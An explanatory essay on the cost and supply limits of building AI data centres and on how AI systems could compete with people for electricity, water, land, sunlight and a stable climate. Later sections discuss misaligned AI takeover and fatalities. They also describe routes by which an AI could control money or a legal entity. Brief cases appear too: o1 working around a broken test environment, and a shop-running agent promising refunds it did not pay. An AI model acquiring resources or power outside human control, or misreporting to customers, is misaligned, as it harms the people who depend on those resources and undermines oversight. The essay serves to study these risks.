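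| Part | Bernstein, late 2025 | Foxconn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Server racks | $20 billion | $32 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment and the rest | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | $35 billion | $47 billion |

The two may not count the same things as part of the racks, but the racks account for almost all of the difference between them.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI models a site that has a gigawatt of GB200 servers and takes all its power from the grid, and estimates that it costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. In the model, cooling and other overheads add 14% to the servers' power use, the servers run at 71% of capacity on average, and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site's annual electricity bill is therefore

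1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

or about 7% of the total. Foxconn's estimate of $1.3 billion is more than twice as high, and would mean paying about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for a full gigawatt all year. Even so, Foxconn expects the hardware to lose about six times as much in value each year as the site spends on power. The lifespan of the servers matters far more than the price of electricity. If they lasted only three years, Epoch AI's annual cost would rise to about $13 billion.

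A buyer could therefore pay double for electricity and barely notice. Getting the electricity delivered to the site is much harder.

### How long the parts take

In its April report, the IEA gives these waits:

| Part | Wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory | Shortage until at least late 2027 |
| New chip factory | About 2 years to bring into operation |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
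| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

The AI chips themselves have no single waiting time, because big customers reserve them well ahead. The limits on supply have also changed. In 2025 one limit was advanced packaging, the last stage of production, in which a factory encloses the silicon and connects it to power and memory. Then high-bandwidth memory became scarce. The leading AI systems contained less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will probably contain over 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Analysts cited by the IEA think present production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027.

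Gas turbines are scarce partly because few companies make them. GE Vernova is one of only three manufacturers in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026), and in January it had sold out through 2028. By July, GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 gigawatts under contract, nearly six years of output at its current rate of 20 gigawatts a year. It expected to finish the year mostly sold out through 2030, with more than half of its 2031 production sold. Siemens Energy is booked out until its 2028 financial year and says the market is short of supply rather than demand, S&P Global reports. GE Vernova's orders had slowed by November but were still strong, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

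A customer who orders a turbine today can usually buy only a place in the queue. GE Vernova (2026) told an investor conference that customers often pay 20% to 25% of the turbine contract to reserve a production slot, before they have hired anyone to build the power station or arranged its fuel supply. Root reports in *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* that the Canadian company Maxim Power agreed to pay a nonrefundable deposit for a slot before negotiating the turbine's price. These customers are exchanging money, a general resource, for a specific one years before they can use it, because they expect a slot to be more useful than money by then. An AI system that foresaw the same shortage would have reason to do the same, contrary to the advice to keep wealth flexible while plans are uncertain.

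The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. New technology and more flexible rules could let grids connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term, so some of the shortage comes from how grid operators allocate capacity rather than from a lack of wires.

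The IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that the strain will continue. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and could use roughly 1,000 a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts and identifies power grids rather than chips as the main bottleneck. Fifty gigawatts is roughly the United Kingdom's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak if developers built them all, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), but many announced projects are at a very early stage.

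A data centre needs all its parts before it can open, so the slowest one determines when it opens. If the servers take one year, the transformers three and the grid connection six, paying extra to get the transformers in two years would not make it open any sooner.

An owner can try to avoid the longest wait by generating its own power. By Epoch AI's figures, about $7.9 billion of the yearly cost is for things other than electricity, so a fully equipped site without power would waste nearly $22 million a day. A $4 billion private gas plant would pay for itself if it let the site open six months sooner. But the plant needs turbines too, and it needs a lot of spare capacity because servers' power use is erratic. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half a site's rated load within a second. The IEA calculates that on-site gas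 generation has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves, and doubts that it is necessarily faster than waiting for the grid.

### Renting capacity and building it

Small amounts of money can be turned into compute almost immediately. At $4 per chip per hour, a customer with an account at a cloud provider could rent 1,000 AI chips for a day for $96,000, and could start within minutes if the provider had them available. The customer doesn't have to wait for an electrical transformer because the data center already has one.

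Renting compute becomes much harder at larger scales. Foxconn's one-gigawatt site would hold about 256,000 chips, and no provider is likely to leave that many of its newest chips idle. Anyone who wanted to rent them all within a week would have to outbid the current users. This would not increase the world's total compute, because that requires building more capacity, which takes years.

Some companies have built quickly by buying or renting equipment and grid connections that already existed. xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis to a gigawatt within 12 months, according to Quartz. It got power early partly by renting gas turbines from a company that already owned them. The AI companies that bid for bitcoin miners were paying for grid connections that the miners had obtained years before. Money can therefore shorten one buyer's wait as long as there are turbines to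 rent or miners to buy out, but each deal leaves fewer for the next buyer.

The distinction also affects how we should expect an AI system to use money. A system with a deadline next month could use only existing capacity, so its plans would depend on what was for rent and who else wanted it. If it were planning over ten years, it could order new plants and would have reason to order them early.

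### How a large buyer raises its own prices

A shopper who buys one more loaf doesn't affect the price of bread. A buyer with a large share of the market does, and then pays the higher price for everything it buys. Let P be the market price and s the buyer's share of all purchases. Let e be the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which other buyers cut back. One more unit then costs the buyer

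P × (1 + s / (e + (1 − s)d))

Factories can produce enough high-end memory to equip about 25 gigawatts a year. A company equipping one gigawatt a year would need about 4% of that output, and one equipping ten gigawatts would need 40%. If e is 0.2 and d is 0.5 in the short run, an extra unit costs the smaller buyer 6% more than the market price and the larger buyer 80% more. The largest buyers therefore gain the most from waiting while manufacturers build new factories. In that time e might rise to 2, which would reduce the larger buyer's extra cost to about 17%.

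Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, as stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks', and the IEA identifies AI as the main cause. Buyers can also face higher prices when they make up a minority of demand. Data centres account for only about 20% of the gigawatts of turbines GE Vernova has under contract, but its equipment orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20% above those of late 2025. Other customers also wanted more turbines, so data centres caused only part of that rise.

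An agent's wealth at market prices overstates what it could obtain. An AI system with a trillion dollars could in theory buy 21 gigawatts of data centres at Foxconn's price. But that would take about 85% of a year's supply of high-end memory, and other buyers would bid against it.

Money can also run short. The largest data centre companies plan $715 billion of capital spending in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, which will use almost all the cash their businesses generate. The IEA thinks data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. AI companies can't fund that alone, so how fast data centres are built will depend on whether lenders and shareholders expect a good return.

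### Things with no listed price

Some of what a data centre needs is not for sale to every buyer, and some is not for sale at all. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has repeatedly changed which chips the rules cover. A Chinese company can't lawfully get a restricted chip without a licence, however much it offers. Smugglers have sold some at a premium, and some Chinese companies have rented chips in data centres abroad. Like Walzer's blocked exchanges, the restrictions are incomplete, but they could still make an AI system's access to chips depend on the nationality of the company that runs it.

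Money doesn't guarantee a permit either. A developer can pay the application fee, hire good lawyers and offer to build a town a new road, but it can't lawfully buy an official's approval. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents and officials blocked or delayed 20 American data center projects worth about $98 billion, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch that the IEA cites.

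Raising wages doesn't quickly produce more skilled workers. An American electrician typically spends four or five years as an apprentice. A developer that doubled its wages could staff a site within weeks by attracting electricians from other projects, which would then fall behind. Higher pay across the whole industry would mostly shift delays from one project to another until new apprentices qualified. Robots that could do the wiring would reduce the need for electricians, but the developer would then have to wait for the robots.

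### How far an AI system can hold and spend money

An AI system faces a further difficulty as a buyer because it lacks legal personality, the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Companies have legal personality, but no major legal system extends it to AI, and the US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against doing so. Banks must also identify their customers, so an account belongs to a person or an organisation even if software makes every payment.

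This restricts ownership more than spending. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if nobody reviewed what the programs did. An AI system can therefore buy a great deal if a person or company is willing to be the legal buyer.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a program could in effect control a legal person. Someone would set up an American limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow the program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Other scholars dispute this, and under the model law on which many states base their rules, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. A simpler route is to find a person who will cooperate. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin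 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media. Its wallet was soon worth over a million dollars because enthusiasts sent it a cryptocurrency that the chatbot had promoted. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet.

Cryptocurrency removes one obstacle to an AI spending money, since anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend its contents, and a program can store a key. Technology companies have also built payment systems for AI agents. With x402, which Coinbase launched in 2025, a website can respond to a program's request with a price, and the program can pay in digital currency and receive the data seconds later. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, keeps people more closely involved. The user signs a digital mandate specifying what the agent may buy and on what terms, so a shop or bank can check that someone authorised the purchase.

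An AI that can spend money may still spend it badly. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude found suppliers, set prices and asked people to restock the shelves. The shop lost money in its first trial, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to customers who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15.

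Anthropic described a second phase that December. Newer models had better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and they largely stopped making losses. They were still easy to mislead. One was ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered later, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When *Wall Street Journal* staff tested a similar machine in their newsroom, they talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

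Results in simulations improved quickly after that. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine, though it sometimes promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the losses of 2025 are a poor guide to what the best systems could now earn.

However skilled an AI system was, it would find some things easier to buy than others. It can rent cloud computers through a web page, using an account in somebody else's name and without talking to anyone. A gas turbine would be much harder to buy. GE Vernova has only about 100 customers for the turbines it has under contract, so a new buyer with no history would stand out. The buyer would also need a site, a permit, a fuel supplier and a construction firm, and the people providing each would want to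 know who was paying and who would be liable if the project failed. Most of this would be easier for an AI system that already handled purchasing for a large company, because the company would supply the name, the credit record and the signatures.

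## Where AI and humans need the same resources

An AI system that gathers resources endangers people only if they depend on the same resources, or if it damages something else they depend on. People and machines share some needs but not others. The table assumes an AI system that runs on computers, builds things out of metal and no longer needs people's help.

| What people need | Would the AI need it too? | Could the AI harm people's supply as a side effect? |
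|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, by overloading the grid |
| Land | Yes, for solar panels, mines and computers | Yes, by contaminating it |
| Fresh water | Some, for cooling and chip-making | Yes, by polluting it |
| Metals | Yes | Hardly |
| Sunlight | Yes, for power | Yes, by shading the Earth |
| Farmland | It needs the space but not the fertile soil | Yes, by building on it |
| Breathable air | No, unless it burns fuel | Yes, by polluting it |
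| A narrow range of temperatures | No, computers tolerate a wider range | Yes, through waste heat |

Competition for metals is less likely to threaten anyone's survival than competition for any other shared resource. Ordinary rock contains enormous amounts of metal, and all the iron in human bodies weighs less than the steel the world produces in ten minutes.

### Data centres and household bills

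People and AI companies already compete for electricity. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, and one forecast puts their share at 9% to 17% by 2030. This extra demand can lower or raise the price for everyone else. Suppose a town's power lines cost $10 million a year, its customers use 100 million kilowatt-hours, and each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents to generate. The average price needed to cover these costs is 20 cents. If a data centre doubles the town's use, the cost of the lines falls to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the price to 15 cents. But if the extra demand also raises the cost of generation to 18 cents, the price rises to 23 cents.

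Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that sharing the fixed costs had the larger effect in the recent past. They estimate that data centres lowered household electricity prices by 6% between 2019 and 2024 in the average customer's state. Companies may prefer to build where electricity is getting cheaper, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. To avoid this, they predicted each state's data centres from the length of the interstate highways planned there in 1947, which they argue is otherwise unrelated to electricity prices after adjusting for population and income. The highways are a fairly weak predictor. They also warn that future shortages could reverse the effect.

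Other researchers find small increases or none. A Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper on 42 utilities, reported in Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026), estimates that data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices between 2020 and 2025, about 4% of the total rise, and $5.40 to industrial prices. That is $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. An MIT paper puts the increase in household prices at 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). That is just under $4 a month for the same household at July 2026 prices. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect when it compared bills between utilities.

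The burden on some households can be larger than these averages suggest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that poorer rural households have paid a disproportionate share of the cost.

The increases could become much larger if demand grows faster than supply. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, the projects would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household electricity costs, or $16.40 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of this would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. If developers could build new gas plants near the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents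 per kilowatt-hour.

Researchers at Harvard Law School warn that utilities may also pass the cost of new power infrastructure for data centres on to households. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a Meta data centre that needs 2.2 gigawatts, about twice the peak demand of New Orleans, and $3 billion of new power infrastructure. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect other customers from such costs.

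If electricity became scarce, data centres could afford to pay far more for it than households do now. The one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model costs $8.5 billion a year and uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to earn about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour to break even. The average American household pays about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilities don't auction households' supply, but if they did, AI companies could outbid many people for all but the electricity they need most.

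### Water and land

Data centres use water mainly to get rid of heat. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a one-gigawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation would need about 36 million litres a day, roughly what 120,000 Americans use at home. The site could instead circulate the same water through closed pipes and cool it with fans and chillers, which takes more electricity. A data centre can therefore use electricity in place of some of its cooling water, while people have no substitute for drinking water.

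Data centres use a small share of the water supply in the United States as a whole, but their share can be large locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, about 0.1% of what public water systems supply. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Bloomberg News reported in 2025 that about two thirds of the data centres built or planned in the United States since 2022 were in places already short of water.

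Generating power takes much more land than computing does. Meta's 2.2-gigawatt project began with 2,250 acres of former farmland in Louisiana. Running it entirely on solar power would take about 53,000 acres, assuming 6 acres per megawatt of panels and an average output of a quarter of their maximum. A thousand such projects would use more than four times as much electricity as the United States does today and occupy about 6% of its farmland. AI is therefore a long way from crowding out American agriculture, though an industry that doubled every year would grow from one such project to a thousand in only ten years.

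People object well before then. Watten and colleagues cite a poll in which about 70% of Americans opposed having a data centre near them, and report that many cities and towns have imposed moratoriums or resisted projects. Existing AI systems depend on companies that have to obey such rules. People disagree about what would happen with a superintelligent AI if nobody could enforce those rules.

### Whether a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight

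In the long run, the largest resource that people and AI share is sunlight. It grows nearly all our food and keeps the Earth from freezing. Tipler's claim that resources are too abundant for powerful agents to bother with ours looks strongest here, because the Earth receives so little of the Sun's output. Sunlight at the Earth's distance d has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth blocks a disc of radius R. Its share is

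πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3.0 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, with a gap that let light through to the Earth. It would still collect more than 99.9999999% of the light.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a superintelligence wouldn't give up resources just because the loss would be small. He puts the fortune of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to you unless he has some reason to want you to have it.

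Commenters on the post objected that Arnault does give money to charity, and that people would be asking only to keep sunlight they already have. Both points help explain why a person might agree to such a request, but they assume that the person cares about others or about fairness. Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that cares about neither, and he is right about that AI. He also notes that an AI that did care wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive, because 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

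Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between harvesting the Sun and the biosphere, because it can do both. Even if it left the biosphere alone, he adds, life on Earth would freeze once a Dyson sphere cut off the sunlight.

The second point is much stronger than the first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' figure of 100 million joules of biomass per square metre implies about 1.5 × 10²² joules for all of Earth's land. The Sun emits that much energy in 40 millionths of a second. Burning forests might help an AI still confined to the Earth, but would add almost nothing to the energy supply of one that could enclose the Sun.

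Yudkowsky's argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want nearly all the Sun's light. He thinks commercial pressure makes this likely, since a company whose AI was content with one small solar panel would call it a failure and build another. As evidence that training produces tenacity, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and make it output the secret text. The test shows persistence at an assigned task, which is weak evidence of a desire for unlimited energy.

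### The price of sparing people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, in their model, an agent that cares a little about a region will still strip it if the resources there improve the agent's results elsewhere by more than the most it could lose in the region itself. Whether the agent spares people therefore depends on how much it cares about them compared with how much it could gain by taking their resources.

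In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that an AI would gain very little by not keeping people alive. He thinks that keeping them alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and that this delay would be its main loss. By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Greenblatt estimates that even preserving the Earth's environment would reduce an AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might reduce those resources by only a trillionth, though many people would not regard that as survival.

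In the long run, an AI would give up even less by leaving the Earth its usual sunlight. If the AI controlled 100 billion stars, that sunlight would be only about 5 parts in 10²¹ of their light. The sacrifice would be greatest at the beginning, when the AI has only the Earth to work with and people occupy much of the best land.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, likewise estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would happily spend more than that on all sorts of causes, including the treatment of fictional characters. An AI that had learned from people might easily end up with a preference this strong.

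*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* reproduces an exchange in which Soares doubts this. He accepts that an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to helping people in exactly the right way might give them an enjoyable future, but says there are many other ways to care about weaker beings. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived, or decide that some altered version of humanity deserved the resources more. Christiano replies that people do care about what actual cows want. He adds that AI systems learn from human writing in an environment that rewards kindness, but neither he nor Soares can point to an AI powerful enough to test their views.

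A slight concern for people may also be too weak to protect them, even though sparing them would take only a tiny share of the agent's resources. The reachable universe contains up to about 20 billion galaxies, so a month's delay would lose roughly a third of a galaxy. An agent that valued every star equally would accept that delay only if it cared more about humanity than about tens of billions of stars. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, an online comment on Greenblatt's argument, raises this difficulty. One reply was that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That is reassuring about agents whose values resemble ours, but it is little evidence of how an agent that values only paperclips would act.

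Greenblatt also describes cases in which sparing people would require a larger sacrifice from an AI. An impatient agent that discounts the future at 1% a year would lose about 0.08% of the value of its plans by waiting a month, which is nearly a million times as large as a loss of one billionth. Competition between AI systems could also make waiting harmful to the one that waits. Suppose two rivals have equally large industries that double every month, and will eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size. If one delays by a month to protect people, it ends up half as large as the other and receives a third of the resources instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, even though the delay barely reduces the total the two receive.

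Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized power, about half of all people would die and there would be a 25% chance of extinction. He attributes more than half of that chance to industrial expansion. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either few deaths or complete extinction, because people would fight back. To spare them, an AI would have to care enough to choose a more demanding way of overpowering them without bloodshed. The estimates of a month's delay apply to an AI that has already won, so they leave out this added burden.

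### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living

Another reason for optimism is that people might have something to offer AI systems in trade. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

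Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both, but its advantage is larger for buns. So it makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries get what they wanted in less time.

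The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. Freedonia saves only one hour by trading. If it could save two by taking over Sylvania's land, it would gain more from conquest, as long as conquest took less than an hour's work. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model compares trade and conquest in the same way.

Peaceful trade doesn't guarantee that people can feed themselves either. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) explains when trade could still support them. Suppose that in an hour, some compute can produce either $1,000 worth of medical advice or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of advice. Using the compute for medicine would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so it makes sense to hire the doctor, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.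 If compute stays scarce and valuable, people might keep well-paid jobs however capable AI becomes.

This works because the doctor doesn't need compute. But she does need energy and land, which the AI's owners could also use to make more compute. Smith accepts that they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He thinks the rising cost of chip factories may prevent this, and favours limits on data centres' use of energy and land in case it doesn't. Current shortages of memory and grid connections support his view, but they may not last.

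If machines become cheap, a person's wage could fall below the rent on the land that feeds them. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. That much land could generate about 470 kilowatt-hours a day if it held solar panels spaced as on the solar farms needed for Meta's site. Suppose a robot could do a man's daily work with 10 kilowatt-hours, and robots cost almost nothing. No employer would pay the man much more than the price of 10 kilowatt-hours. Even if panels and maintenance used up four fifths of the value of the electricity, the land that feeds him could earn its owner the price of 94 kilowatt-hours a day. His wage would cover about a tenth of that rent. He would starve, even though he would still be better off working than refusing to trade, as comparative advantage implies.

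Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches the same conclusion with a standard economic model. Let output be

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and artificial), K is capital and W is land or some other input that nobody can make more of. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is aY/L. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by n while land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. With c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase halves the wage unless technology becomes twice as productive.

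Better technology has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it may keep doing so for many years. But physics limits how far technology can improve, and once progress slows, more AI workers will push wages down. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. Whether or not those guesses are right, he is correct that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars still replaced most of them because cars made better use of the space and labour that stables required.

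Unlike horses, people can own property, which gives them some protection. If the man in the example owned his 1,900 square metres, he could grow his own food or live comfortably on the rent. Barnett notes that dividends, welfare payments or charity could also support people whose wages were too low. This protection depends on people's property rights surviving, and an AI that could profit by ignoring those rights would have no economic reason to respect them.

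### What an AI could ruin without wanting it

An AI is less likely to compete with people for things it can't use. It would have no reason to hoard breathable air or buy land for its fertile soil, but it would also have no reason to protect either. Suppose a brewery and a tannery both draw water from a river upstream of a village. The brewery needs to keep the river clean because dirty water would spoil its beer. The tannery uses less water than the brewery, but it could keep making leather even if it poisoned the whole river.

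People already live with a mild version of this problem. Some data centres run gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and the exhaust pollutes their neighbours' air but doesn't slow the computers. The companies that run AI systems still employ people who need breathable air, so they have some reason to keep it clean. A system that did all its work with robots would not have that reason, and might even prefer an atmosphere without oxygen, because oxygen corrodes metal.

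Temperature could become a more serious problem. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat from our machines therefore has almost no effect on the climate, although the carbon dioxide from burning fuel has a large one. But if an AI built fusion reactors that released 12,000 terawatts, the Earth would have to radiate 10% more heat. Radiated heat increases with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet would warm by about

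255 × (1.1^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 6 °C

where 255 K is the temperature at which the Earth now radiates to space. The figure leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled every year would get there in just over nine years.

Christiano considers this sort of damage from rapid industrialisation a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere, and Greenblatt suggests that an unrestrained expansion might boil the oceans. An AI could avoid much of the heating by moving its industry into space, but that would take time, and its computers could tolerate temperatures that would kill people and crops.

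Competition for electricity raises household bills, so people can notice it and object. Nobody sells breathable air or a stable climate, so an AI could damage both without raising any prices. People would have to measure the damage themselves and make the AI's owners stop or pay while they still had the power to do so.
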